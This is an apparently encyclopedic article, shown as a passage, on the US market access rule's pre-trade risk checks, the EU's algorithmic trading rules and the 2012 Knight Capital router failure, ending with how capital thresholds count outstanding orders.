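# Pre-trade risk checks, the Knight Capital loss and spending limits for AI agents

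## What a pre-trade check is and what the market access rule requires

On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router (a program that sends orders to stock markets) at the US broker Knight Capital built up billions of dollars of unwanted share positions in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

A pre-trade check is an automated test that an order must pass before it reaches a market. Software compares the order with limits the broker has set, such as on its price, its size or the total sum at stake, and rejects any order that breaks one of them. In the United States, such checks have been compulsory since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, 21 months before the Knight loss, and Knight later became the first firm to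 pay a penalty under it.

### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares in a listed company. The fund cannot itself send the order to a stock exchange, because US law reserves exchange membership for registered broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers, themselves or both) and people associated with them. The fund therefore instructs a broker-dealer, whose systems send the order to the exchange under the firm's exchange-assigned identifier. The exchange matches the order with an offer to sell and sends back a report of the execution. The order might instead go to an alternative trading system, which matches buyers and sellers without being a registered exchange and may accept subscribers who are not broker-dealers.

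An order of that size rarely goes out in one piece. The instruction to buy 50,000 shares is the parent order, and a router fills it by sending smaller child orders, perhaps 250 for 200 shares each, to whichever venues offer good prices. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's counterpart to parts of the market access rule, similarly distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that generate and submit the orders to carry out those decisions.

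A check can sit at several points along this path. The fund may have limits in its own trading software. The broker-dealer can test the parent order when it arrives, each child order as it leaves, or both. Some exchanges also offer checks at the point of entry. A check covers only the orders that pass through it. A test of the parent order alone will approve a purchase of 50,000 shares, but it will not stop a router that keeps sending child orders after the fund has its 50,000. In the release that adopted the market access rule, the SEC (2010) wrote that orders must go through the broker-dealer's controls immediately before they go to the exchange, which means that a firm that splits its orders must test the child orders.

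In post-trade monitoring, staff or software watch the positions and losses that build up after the exchange has executed orders. Because it uses completed trades, it gives a firmer figure for what the firm owns and owes, but it can catch a problem late. The SEC gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth $6,000, so the algorithm sends $6 million in orders every second. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The firm would lose much less than that, and some of the orders might not be filled. A pre-trade limit of $50 million would stop the orders after a little over eight seconds, without staff having to notice the problem.

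### Naked access

By 2010 many broker-dealers let large customers such as hedge funds trade electronically under the broker-dealer's own identifier. Under direct market access, the customer's orders passed through the broker-dealer's systems on their way to the exchange. Under sponsored access, the orders bypassed those systems and went straight to the market, in some cases over an outside technology firm's equipment. The broker-dealer could still arrange for someone to check a sponsored customer's orders. The industry called sponsored access without such checks "unfiltered" or "naked" access.

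Customers could trade faster this way, because passing orders through the broker-dealer's computers adds delay, and they could keep their trading strategies confidential. The arrangement could also lower exchange fees, because exchanges gave volume discounts and a broker-dealer could qualify for them by pooling many customers' orders under one identifier.

How much trading went through naked access, with no check by the firm answerable for it, is uncertain. The SEC cited an estimate of 38 percent of average daily volume in the US stock market, from a December 2009 press report based on work by the research firm Aite Group. Lime Brokerage gave the SEC a range of 10 to 38 percent, and thought naked access probably made up a much larger share of orders than of trades.

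The broker-dealer was legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, but with naked access it might not know what that trading was and had no way to control it. The SEC understood that some broker-dealers relied only on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place.

The SEC also cited several incidents. In September 2008 shares in Google fell by as much as 93 percent after a single market participant sent a burst of erroneous orders to an exchange. A year later Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million. Press reports attributed the loss to weak controls over another broker that traded through it and had far exceeded its credit limits. In January 2010 erroneous trades pushed shares in the chip designer Rambus down by about 35 percent within the day. The SEC presented these as errors connected with market access in general, so they are poor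 evidence of how much harm naked access did compared with other arrangements. It relied more on the risk that, with faster trading, a mistake would do more damage before anybody reacted and could spread through linked markets. It illustrated that speed with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices fell more than 5 percent in minutes and then recovered.

### From proposal to compliance

The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which US broker-dealers regulate themselves, had already issued guidance on electronic access. In January 2010 the SEC approved a stricter rule for the Nasdaq exchange, but Nasdaq then postponed it. The SEC wanted one standard for every market, so that nobody could seek out the market with the most lenient rules. Its proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), appeared in the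 Federal Register on 26 January 2010.

The proposal drew 47 comment letters, nearly all of which supported its aim, but commenters disagreed about its scope and cost. Several argued that small brokers used sponsored access to match the speed and fee discounts of larger rivals and might go out of business without it. The SEC accepted that the rule could lead to mergers among small firms and higher trading costs, but judged that ending unfiltered access justified these effects. It estimated that the initial technology work would take an average firm 150 hours in-house or cost about $35,000 from an outside supplier. One commenter expected outside maintenance to cost more than $1 million a year, and another put the purchase of suitable systems at over $2 million a year. Part of the gap arises because the SEC averaged across firms, most of which it believed already had pre-trade controls and would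 need only small changes. Its average is therefore a poor guide to the cost for a firm that had relied on unfiltered access and had to start from nothing.

The SEC adopted the rule on 3 November 2010, largely as proposed. It took effect on 14 January 2011, and firms had until 14 July 2011 to comply. Two weeks before that deadline, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) extended it to November 2011 for certain requirements. The whole rule therefore applied to Knight for at least eight months before the loss.

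### Who must comply

Under paragraph (a) of the rule, a broker-dealer has "market access" if it can trade on an exchange as a member or on an alternative trading system as a subscriber. A broker-dealer also has it if it operates an alternative trading system that admits subscribers who are not broker-dealers. The SEC added these operators after the consultation because orders from such subscribers would otherwise have reached a market without going through any broker-dealer's checks. The SEC estimated that the definition covered 1,375 of about 5,178 registered broker-dealers. The rule does not apply to a broker-dealer that reaches the markets only through another broker-dealer, because the firm providing the access is responsible for the checks.

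The rule covers orders for shares, options, exchange-traded funds and bonds that trade on an exchange or alternative trading system. It also covers the quotes of market makers, dealers who continuously post prices at which they will buy and sell. SEC staff confirmed this in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which guides firms but does not bind them as the rule does. The rule does not cover futures contracts.

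The rule also applies when a broker-dealer trades with its own money. Some commenters wanted the SEC to address only naked access. The SEC replied that a breached limit or a malfunctioning computer creates the same risks whether the firm is trading for a customer or for itself. A firm must therefore check its own trading systems even if it trusts them, which matters for the Knight Capital case.

The rule makes an exception for broker-dealers that exchanges use to forward orders to other markets showing a better price. Another broker-dealer has just checked these orders, so the SEC saw no use in repeating every check. It still required the routing brokers to check for erroneous and duplicate orders, because forwarding can itself introduce errors.

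Under the general duty in paragraph (b), every covered firm must put risk controls and procedures for supervising them in place, document them and keep them working. They must be "reasonably designed" to deal with the dangers that come with sending orders to a market, including financial losses and breaches of regulation. The firm must also keep a written description of the controls in its records.

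### The checks themselves

Paragraph (c) lists what the system must include. The first item, (c)(1)(i), requires the firm to set credit and capital thresholds in advance and reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC's staff uses "credit threshold" for a limit on a customer's trading and "capital threshold" for a limit on the firm's trading for itself. The firm must set aggregate thresholds for each customer and for itself, and where appropriate it adds narrower ones for a single security or sector. Orders count toward the thresholds when they are entered, because an order sent to market can become a trade before any report arrives.

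Under (c)(1)(ii), the firm must also block orders that look like mistakes because they fall outside suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, or appear to duplicate an earlier order. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders total $4,000, so a threshold on total exposure would miss the error, but a test against the current market price would catch it. A malfunctioning program, by contrast, may send thousands of small orders at sensible prices. Each would pass a test of single orders, and they would continue until the running total hit a threshold, so a firm needs both kinds of test.

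Paragraph (c)(2) turns to compliance with the law. The firm must have controls reasonably designed to:

- block orders that fail a legal requirement which a firm can meet only before the order goes out, such as a halt in trading or the conditions for selling shares short;
- block orders in securities that the customer or the firm itself may not trade;
- keep trading systems closed to everyone except people and accounts that the firm has approved;
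- give surveillance staff an immediate report of each execution.

The last item adds post-trade monitoring to a rule that is mainly about pre-trade checks. The SEC described the reports as a supplement that helps firms spot violations and measure their financial exposure more precisely. It did not require surveillance for fraud or market manipulation to be as fast, and left firms to do it in good time. Several commenters feared that the paragraph would create new legal duties. The SEC answered that it only requires firms to have working mechanisms for meeting their existing duties.

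### Direct and exclusive control

Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker-dealer that has market access. The SEC wrote it to stop broker-dealers from leaving customers or suppliers to set up and maintain the checks. The broker-dealer's own staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and only they may change the settings. If a hedge fund reaches its credit limit during the trading day, only the broker-dealer can raise it.

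A broker-dealer can have this control without building the software itself. It may buy its checks from a supplier, run them on the supplier's premises or use tools that an exchange provides. The supplier may carry out routine maintenance, and may change a setting if the broker-dealer gives a specific instruction each time. The broker-dealer must investigate for itself whether the tool works, rather than rely on the supplier's assurances, even when an exchange provides the tool.

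The supplier must also be independent of the customer whose orders the tool will check. The SEC said it would look at the substance of the relationship, so a supplier with no ownership tie to the customer can still fail to qualify as independent if the two have business dealings that could interfere with effective checks.

Customers and some brokers objected. Sophisticated trading firms argued that their own risk software was as good as anything a broker-dealer could buy, and that passing orders through a second system would slow them down. One commenter said the delay could destroy the business model of certain brokers and options traders. Another suggested, as a compromise, that the broker-dealer buy the customer's risk system, disable the customer's control over it and use it to monitor that customer. The SEC rejected these ideas, reasoning that customers who build the tools that check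 them are in effect policing themselves, while the broker-dealer bears the immediate financial risk of every order. Customers can still add stricter limits of their own.

The reasoning is that a customer that wants to trade has a motive to loosen a limit just when the limit starts to restrict its trading. This holds even if the customer's software is sophisticated and effective, as the SEC conceded it might be.

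The one exception allows the broker-dealer, by written contract and after a thorough investigation, to hand particular regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the end investor better. Surveillance for insider trading is an example, because the broker-dealer with market access may see only the pooled trades of many investors. The exception does not cover the credit and capital thresholds or the checks for erroneous orders, and the broker-dealer providing access remains responsible for the checks it hands over. The SEC's staff said in 2014 that a broker-dealer may not let an affiliate control its checks merely because they belong to the same group.

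All of this separates the broker-dealer from outsiders, but the paragraph does much less to separate roles inside the firm. When a broker-dealer trades for itself, the same company sends the orders and sets the limits, and the text of the rule does not require the staff who choose the thresholds to be independent of the traders.

### Annual review and the chief executive's certificate

Paragraph (e) requires the firm to have a system for regularly reviewing whether the controls work and fixing problems promptly. The firm must review its market access business at least once a year under written procedures and document the result. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance for firms, treats periodic testing of the financial controls as the basis for that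 certification.

Eleven comment letters discussed this paragraph. Several commenters called it burdensome, and some asked whether a chief risk officer or an outside firm could sign instead. The SEC kept the duty with the chief executive because it thought the risks were serious enough to be the responsibility of the most senior management and that a personal signature would get business and compliance staff talking to each other. It did let firms put the certificate in the same document as others they already had to produce. The certificate's value depends on the review behind it, and the rule leaves most of the content of that review to the firm.

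### What "reasonably designed" leaves to the firm

The words "reasonably designed" qualify almost every duty described so far. The rule does not specify a dollar amount, a permitted distance from the market price or approved software. The SEC rejected a single standard for all firms, and expected a broker serving small private investors to use different controls from one serving high-speed traders. Commenters mostly welcomed this flexibility, though some were worried by parts of it. One feared that a firm could break the rule by failing to add narrower thresholds for particular securities when nobody had told it which ones it needed. The SEC answered that each firm should decide by assessing its own business and customers.

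No written rule forbids any particular threshold, but the SEC's staff say that setting one takes reasonable business judgement. They say the firm should be ready to show why it chose the amount, how the amount meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the amount is still suitable. A firm would find it hard to defend a threshold so high that no plausible accident would reach it.

The financial checks must run automatically before an order leaves the firm and block any order that fails; warning the firm's staff afterwards is not enough. The SEC staff's answers allow manual checks only when no electronic system plays a part in the execution, as when a broker on an exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person.

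The wording also implies that the legal test concerns the design of the controls. A large loss does not by itself prove a violation, and a firm can violate the rule without losing money if its thresholds are arbitrary or its checks are placed where dangerous orders bypass them. This leaves firms with some uncertainty, because they may learn that their controls fell short only when a regulator examines them or something goes wrong.

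### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

The European Union wrote comparable duties into Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements its main law on securities markets. The European Commission published the regulation on 31 March 2017, and it applied from 3 January 2018. It is aimed at firms that trade by algorithm and firms that give clients electronic access, so its scope is narrower than that of the US rule, which covers every order from a firm with market access. Its list of controls is more specific than the US rule's.

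Article 15 lists the pre-trade checks that a firm must have. They include price collars, which block or cancel orders priced outside set limits, maximum values and volumes for a single order, and a cap on the number of times a firm may submit, change or cancel orders. The firm must also limit repeated executions. After a preset number, the system disables the trading strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The US rule has no requirement this specific. Its nearest equivalents are the tests for duplicate orders and for orders that are excessive over a short period. As in the United States, the firm chooses the limits. For example, Article 15 treats an order as too large if it is "uncommonly large", and the firm decides what size counts.

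Article 12 requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue. To make that possible, they must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The text of the market access rule requires firms to stop bad orders from entering the market but does not mention cancelling those already there.

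The two systems agree closely on who controls the checks. A firm that gives clients electronic access must pass all their orders through its own pre-trade controls, and only that firm may set or change the limits. The European Commission went further on separation inside the firm by requiring that real-time monitoring involve a risk function that does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The same function must verify any order that the firm wants to send after a check has blocked it.

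Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, a doctoral thesis in law at Oxford, praises the overall structure of the EU regime but criticizes its choice of which algorithms to cover. She argues that the regime rests in part on a mistaken belief that simpler execution algorithms carry less risk than others, and so leaves unregulated a type of trading software that can do significant damage. She proposes extending the regime's definition to all execution algorithms. The Knight loss gives her argument some support, since it began in a router, a program for carrying out orders.

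## How Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital opened in 1995 to carry out orders for discount brokers, as Knight Capital Group (2012) told a congressional committee six weeks before the loss. By then, its own and its customers' trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

The fullest public account of the loss is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against Knight's broker-dealer subsidiary. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so the findings were never contested at a hearing. Knight's own statements at the time gave little detail. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed "a large bug" in a television interview, according to *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients* (Goff, 2012). The SEC described a chain of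 decisions that began nine years before the loss.

### Unused code, a moved counter and a reused flag

The fault occurred in SMARS, the router that turned Knight's parent orders into child orders. It handled about 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another application, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. The move had disconnected the counter from Power Peg. Nothing activated the function for the next seven years, but if anything had, it would have kept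 sending child orders after the parent order was full.

In July 2012 the SEC approved a one-year pilot of the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) scheme for the orders of small private investors, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part, and intended it to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused a yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, which had once switched Power Peg on. An order flagged "yes" would go to the new program on an updated server but start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code, so the design was safe only if every server received the update.

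Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code. Nobody noticed that the eighth server still held Power Peg and lacked the new code.

Knight's quarterly report of 9 August, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), gave the impression that the firm had installed the software on the day of the loss. The SEC's dates show that installation began five days earlier, so Knight had some time to compare the servers before the market opened.

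### The 97 e-mails

Knight had another chance to find the fault on the morning of 1 August. Some customers had sent orders that were eligible for the new program but marked for pre-market trading. As SMARS processed these orders, an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight employees at about 8:01 a.m. and had sent 97 automated messages by the time the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

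Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. The SEC concluded that the messages gave Knight a chance to find and fix the error in time.

It is hard to know how much reading the messages would have helped. An employee would have had to recognise the name of a function the firm had dropped in 2003, and the word "disabled" suggested that Power Peg was switched off, when the danger was that it would run. Still, any mention of Power Peg was odd on the day its replacement went live, and 97 messages in an hour and a half would have given a technician good reason to check the servers.

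### From the opening to the last order

When trading opened, seven of the eight servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, each flagged parent order started Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid sequence regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS.

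The defective code processed only 212 parent orders, all small and from retail customers. In about 45 minutes, these led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 executions per parent order and about 1,500 per second. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so an individual trade would have looked ordinary.

SMARS sent "millions of orders" and obtained over 4 million executions, according to the SEC's settlement order. Accounts of the event often give 4 million as the number of orders, as the SEC did in its press release. The numbers of orders and executions can differ because an order can go unfilled or fill in several pieces.

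When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Its gross position, the sum of the two, was about $6.65 billion. The difference between them, about $350 million, badly understates the danger because the stocks Knight held could fall without the stocks it had sold short falling too.

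Knight's trades also moved prices against it. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved more than 10 percent. Shares in the small company Wizzard Software reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

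Knight's buying had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and the firm then had to sell the shares for less than it had paid (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). Similarly, its short selling would push prices down, and it would then have to buy the shares back for more than it had received. The eventual loss was about 7 percent of the gross position.

Knight would have lost much less if its trades had been cancelled, but the NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the 140 stocks in which it identified irregular trading. The law firm CMS (2012) reported that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, called the event "unacceptable". She also said that measures introduced after the 2010 flash crash had limited the damage by halting trading in some volatile stocks and setting clear rules on which trades an exchange could cancel. Those rules gave the rest of the market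 certainty but left Knight with nearly all of its erroneous trades.

Knight said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients. The SEC found that some participants in the wider market had traded at worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others at better prices.

### The rollback that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff tried to find the cause while the system was still sending orders to the market. The trouble had begun on the first day of the new program, so they had some reason to suspect the new code. In one attempted fix, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

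Removing the new code made the problem worse. Those servers still held Power Peg, and further flagged orders now activated it there too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. The SEC did not say when in the 45 minutes this happened or how much it added to the loss.

Returning to the last version that worked is a common response to a failed software update. It failed here because customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". The old version had been harmless before the update because Knight was not sending such orders to SMARS, and removing the new code did not stop them. Knight could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the cause, but it had no written procedures for serious incidents. The SEC wrote that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

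### The safeguards Knight had

On 1 August, Knight had checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for executing customers' orders inside the firm. These checks all came before the router, SMARS, so they tested only the 212 parent orders, which were genuine. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered it. It also had no procedure for halting the router if it behaved abnormally.

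The SEC described only one control on child orders, a price collar. It limited the price of each parent order, and so of its child orders, based on the best market quotes when SMARS received the parent order. A buy order could be priced at most 9.5 percent above the best offer, and a sell order at most 9.5 percent below the best bid. If the best offer for a stock was $10.00, Knight would pay at most $10.95.

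The collar did not apply to the 212 parent orders because Knight received them before the market opened and intended them for the opening auction, in which an exchange sets the day's first price for a stock. Even where the collar applied, it limited only the price of an order, not the number of orders.

Knight also had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count orders that were in the market and not yet executed. The firm had no overall capital threshold that would automatically block new orders.

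Knight had set a sensible limit on the right account, but had not linked it to any automatic stop. The "33 Account" temporarily held several kinds of position, including executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Once a parent order was full, any further executions had nothing to match, so the shares from Power Peg's trades accumulated there. The account's gross position was limited to $2 million, but the orders continued, and the unwanted positions across the firm eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount.

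Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place. It could not block orders and did not generate automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but PMON did not show limits, so the person watching had to remember that the account was supposed to stay under $2 million. When trading was heavy, PMON's reports fell behind and became inaccurate, as happened on 1 August. Because the 33 Account collected positions from many sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

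PMON warned Knight within minutes, but the warning did little good. The staff who saw the positions still had to use late and unreliable figures to judge how serious they were, trace them to a router and decide to disconnect it. The SEC found that weaknesses in PMON and the 33 Account contributed to Knight's failure to recognise promptly how severe the problem was.

### A $7.5 million warning and the firm's own reviews

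Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a similar incident ten months earlier, in October 2011. It ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems using artificial data, and when trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to produce automated quotes.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. These were reasonable fixes for that desk, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for some other reason. It also still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on out-of-date data. The SEC wrote that Knight had limited its response to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

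The firm's reviews under the market access rule had the same weakness. Before the compliance date in July 2011, Knight's compliance department discussed the controls with business and technology staff, and they concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, an approach that could not reveal missing controls. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order.

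Later reviews repeated the omission. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. They also spent much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its controls, which was incomplete from the start. One draft left out Knight's Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. Knight did not add the market-making desk responsible for the $7.5 million loss to the description until July 2012, the month before the larger loss.

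The annual certificate that Joyce signed in March 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that Joyce believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had given him similar signed statements beforehand, and they also believed they were certifying compliance. The certificate did not expose the gaps because all nine people were relying on reviews that had never covered them.

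### Why the reported loss varies

On 2 August, the day after the event, Knight announced that it had sold the whole erroneous position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) reproduces the statement. Newspapers used this estimate, and Popper noted that it came to about $10 million a minute. Knight repeated it in its quarterly report of 9 August.

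Knight Capital Group (2012) revised the figure in its third-quarter results on 17 October, reporting $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in related professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. A year later, the SEC said that Knight had lost over $460 million on the unwanted positions, but by Knight's accounts only the total with fees exceeded that amount. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the event.

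The news article *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) gave a much larger figure, reporting that the firm had lost $764.3 million in the quarter because of the software fault. Knight reported that figure as the loss attributable to its ordinary shareholders, which included more than the router's trading losses. It included a $143 million write-down of assets and $373.4 million for a "deemed dividend", an accounting entry that arose because Knight had sold its rescuers the right to buy shares below the market price. Before that entry and after a tax benefit, Knight's net loss for the quarter was $389.9 million.

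### The SEC's findings and the penalty

The SEC announced the settlement on 16 October 2013. It found that Knight's controls had not met the requirements of the market access rule from July 2011 until at least the day of the loss. Knight had no adequate check for erroneous orders at the point where SMARS sent orders to the market, and no firm-wide capital threshold that could block an order. Its written description of its controls, its reviews of them and its chief executive's certification were also deficient.

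Knight also committed violations by lacking procedures to ensure that it installed new code properly, to keep old code from running and to guide staff when something went wrong. The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. It thought that including the e-mails in the firm's monitoring could have done the same, and that a retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer worked properly.

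Each of these steps takes little effort and might well have prevented this accident. But they would not help against a different fault, just as the repairs after the $7.5 million loss did not help against this one. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have contained the damage whatever the cause, though it would not have prevented the fault in SMARS. According to the SEC's findings, Knight was required to have both kinds of protection.

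The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the findings on software resembled a separate regulation on the reliability of trading systems, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted. That proposal would not have covered broker-dealers in general. The market access rule does not mention installing code, so the SEC was relying on the general duty in paragraph (b). On this reading, a firm's duties extend to how it maintains the software that sends its orders.

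The SEC also found that Knight had violated the agency's rules on short selling. Many of the erroneous orders were short sales, but Knight had not marked them as such or arranged to borrow the shares, because the faulty code could do neither.

Knight agreed to pay a civil penalty of $12 million, under 3 percent of its loss from the event. It also accepted a censure and an order not to violate the rules again. It had to pay an independent consultant to examine its software development, its order routers, its incident procedures and the automatic link between its capital thresholds and its trading orders. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations, with some room to propose alternatives, and the consultant had to check the results later. The SEC described the violations as willful. In US securities law, this means only that Knight knew what it was doing, and the SEC did not have to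 show that Knight knew it was breaking a rule.

This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, but exchanges had already taken action under it against other firms. WilmerHale cited Nasdaq's settlement with Jefferies & Company in December 2011 and the Chicago Board Options Exchange's settlement with Woodmere Trading in September 2012.

### The rescue and the merger with Getco

The loss ended Knight's independence long before the SEC acted. The firm had reported $365 million in cash at the end of June 2012, less than it lost on 1 August. Its share price fell by 75 percent in two days, to $2.58. Three of its large clients, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, temporarily stopped sending it orders, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012).

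A trading firm depends on short-term funding, which lenders can withdraw from one day to the next. In a notice to shareholders, Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had led to a "liquidity crisis" that would have threatened its ability to keep operating. Knight maintained that its broker-dealers had met their regulatory capital requirements throughout, while the SEC later referred to "significant net capital problems". Both statements could be true if Knight came close to the minimum without falling below it, but the SEC gave no figures.

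On 6 August Knight raised $400 million by selling preferred shares that paid a 2 percent dividend and that buyers could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Goff's sources said the investors were the trading firm Getco, the investment company Blackstone, the brokerages TD Ameritrade and Stifel Nicolaus, and the investment banks Stephens and Jefferies. If they converted all their preferred shares, they would get about 267 million ordinary shares, or roughly 73 percent of the company. The NYSE's rules normally required a shareholder vote on such a deal, but Knight used an exception for companies in financial danger because its audit committee judged that waiting for a vote could ruin the firm.

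The existing shareholders therefore kept about a quarter of the company. They later sued, claiming that Knight had known its controls were deficient. A federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $13 million settlement in March 2015 (Lipkin, 2015, *KCG Pays $13M To End Investors' Suit Over $460M 'Glitch'*).

Knight's clients mostly came back and its business recovered, but in December 2012 it agreed to merge with Getco, after the rival trading firm Virtu Financial also made an offer. Fox Business' *Getco to buy Knight Capital in $1.4 billion deal* gave the terms as $3.75 in cash for each Knight share or one share in the combined company. Knight's shares had been worth about $10 before the loss. The merger took effect on 1 July 2013 and created KCG Holdings. When the SEC imposed its penalty that October, the firm that paid it was a KCG subsidiary.

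## Capital and credit thresholds: checking exposure before each order

Knight had no overall capital threshold. To enforce one, a firm keeps a running total of its exposure, meaning the money its trading has put at risk, and software rejects any order that would push the total over the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, and it is the same for credit thresholds. The harder parts are deciding what belongs in the total and keeping it accurate while many computers send orders at once.

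### The test

In its simplest form, exposure is the gross position plus the value of all outstanding orders, which are those the firm has sent but the market has neither executed nor cancelled. If P is the gross position, O the value of outstanding orders, v the value of the new order and T the threshold, the order passes only if

P + O + v ≤ T

The software works through four steps:

1. Multiply the number of shares by the order's price to get v.
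2. Add v to P + O and compare the sum with T.
3. If the sum exceeds T, reject the order. Otherwise, add v to O and send the order to the market.
4. When the exchange reports a trade, move its value from O to P. When the exchange confirms a cancellation, take the unfilled part of the order out of O.

Suppose the threshold is $10 million. The firm holds $4 million of shares, has sold $2 million short and has $3 million of orders outstanding, so its exposure is $9 million. An order for $800,000 passes and raises the exposure to $9.8 million. Another order for $500,000 would raise the exposure to $10.3 million, so the software rejects it, but an order for $200,000 would still pass.

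Changing an existing order can also raise exposure. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), by FIA, a futures industry trade association, therefore recommends repeating the exposure check whenever a trader modifies an order.

This simple version treats purchases and sales alike, so a firm that has reached its ceiling with $10 million of shares would fail the test if it tried to sell $2 million of them, even though the sale would reduce its exposure. The software can avoid this by counting an order as zero if it sells shares the firm already owns. It must then track which shares are covered by outstanding sell orders, because two orders that each sell the whole holding would leave the firm short.

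A market order has no set price because it tells the exchange to trade at the best price available, so the first step needs an estimate, such as the current quote. The exchange operator Cboe (2026) instead specifies that, for its optional risk limits, a market order adds nothing to exposure until it executes. A program that sent a burst of market orders could therefore exceed one of these limits before the executions registered.

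### Counting orders that have not executed

Execution reports take time to come back, and a fast program can send many more orders in the meantime. If a firm with a $10 million threshold and no positions counts only completed trades, a faulty program could send 100 buy orders of $1 million each before the first report arrives. Every order would pass because the total would still be zero, and if they all filled, the firm would own $100 million of shares. If the firm also counted outstanding orders, the eleventh order would fail the check.

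During the consultation on the market access rule, one commenter proposed counting only executions, either on a rolling basis through the day or after the close. Once trades had exceeded the limit, the firm would block new orders and cancel those still open. The SEC rejected this as too slow for electronic markets. Its staff later ruled out a similar approach called "chase and cancel", in which the firm sends an order that exceeds the limit and immediately sends a cancellation after it, because the order might execute first. They also ruled out "scrambling" an order so that the exchange cannot process it, since this still sends the order to the exchange and could cause operational problems there.

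Counting every order in full forces firms whose orders rarely execute to set thresholds far above the positions they expect to hold. A market maker might offer to buy $50,000 of shares in each of 1,000 companies, for a total of $50 million in outstanding orders. If only 4 percent of them normally fill before the firm changes its quotes, it will end up with about $2 million of shares. It would still need a threshold of at least $50 million to place all the orders, and a faulty program could then build up $50 million of real positions before the check stopped it.

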